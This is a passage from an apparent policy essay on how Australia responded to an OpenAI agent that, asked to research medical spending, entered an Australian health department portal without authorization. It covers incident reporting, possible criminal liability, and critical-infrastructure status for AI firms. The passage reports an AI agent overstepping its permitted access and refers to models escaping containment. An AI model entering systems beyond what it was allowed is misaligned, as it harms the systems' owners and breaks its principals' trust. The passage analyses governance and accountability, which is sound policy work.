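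OpenAI had no obligations under the UN norms, which are for states, but it was subject to Australian law. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that the government would examine whether the company could be criminally charged. Australia's main hacking offences would be hard to apply because they require a person who means to gain access and knows that they have no permission. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on medical spending, and a court cannot convict the AI agent.

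OpenAI also does not seem to have had a clear legal duty to report what its agent had done. Australian rules on reporting cyber incidents mainly cover the organisation that suffers a breach, because the people who wrote them assumed that intruders would not report their own actions. A developer that discovers its own model was the intruder is a new source of such reports, and often the only one that knows about the breach.

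### How Australia responded

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). His government ordered departments to review the security of outdated systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026). In doing so, it sensibly admitted that the portal should not have been so easy to enter.

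The government also set up a rapid review of its own response and of the law. In the review's *Terms of Reference*, the prime minister's department (PM&C) asked which incidents AI companies should have to report and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. It also wanted the findings to inform Australia's work on common international standards for reporting such incidents. This request for cooperation was prompted by an actual incident and is more precise than most that followed the Hugging Face breach.

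Australia's response is still mostly plans. The reviewers recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, and the government did not release their findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty. But the government has promised enforceable standards for frontier AI companies and a regulator that can impose significant penalties, with legislation due in 2027.

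Australia is also considering an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models, which Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes as a world first. The country already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. A company can be guilty when someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent that, and prosecutors need not prove that managers wanted the bribe. A similar offence for AI would mean that prosecutors need not prove a company intended the harm. Courts would still have to decide which steps are reasonable when developers keep discovering new ways for their models to escape.

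OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), promised money for Australian cyber defences and offered to set up a local response team. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). No treaty required any of this, but OpenAI had commercial reasons to repair the relationship because Australia is an attractive place to build AI data centres. Barbados, whose prime minister wants developers to pay when their agents hack a local bank, has much less to bargain with, so it needs a binding rule more.

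### AI developers as critical infrastructure

One proposal would bring AI companies under the existing rules by treating them as critical infrastructure, like power companies and hospitals. A government could do this alone, and Britain took a step in this direction in 2024 when it designated data centres as critical infrastructure. If AI companies had the same status, the norm against damaging critical infrastructure would cover them, and their governments could ask other states for help during an attack.

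The status would be useful against sabotage. If a foreign state corrupted a model that hospitals rely on, or shut down the servers that run it, the victim's government could point to a norm that China, Russia and the United States have all endorsed. The status would do almost nothing against distillation or the theft of weights, both of which AI companies have suffered more than sabotage.

Designating AI companies as critical infrastructure might help more domestically than internationally. Governments usually give critical companies threat intelligence and technical support, and can require them to meet security requirements and report incidents, though these duties depend on national law. In the United States, the designation alone brings mainly advice and coordination, so Congress or a regulator would have to add such requirements to make it worthwhile.

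Critics could object that naming the most important AI companies shows adversaries which ones to target, a drawback Gekker and colleagues also saw in a public declaration on deterrence. They could also object that a long list of critical sectors weakens the norm, because states will not take a prohibition seriously if it covers half the economy. Other countries could use the status too. If China listed DeepSeek and Moonshot, an American operation to disrupt their servers would violate the same norm. How much this counts against the proposal depends on how much one values the freedom to carry out such attacks.

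A more basic problem is that critical-infrastructure rules protect a company from outsiders, when those affected by the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches needed protection from the company. A developer with the new status could receive government help against Chinese spies and still run its next test as carelessly as before. Governments could reduce this problem by tying the status to duties on testing, containment and prompt notice to anyone whose systems a model has entered, including people abroad.

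It would also make sense to protect specific facilities and services instead of whole companies. Large data centres and platforms that distribute models to thousands of other organisations resemble conventional infrastructure because their failure harms many users at once. A laboratory that trains experimental models does not serve the public in that way, and it needs supervision at least as much as protection.
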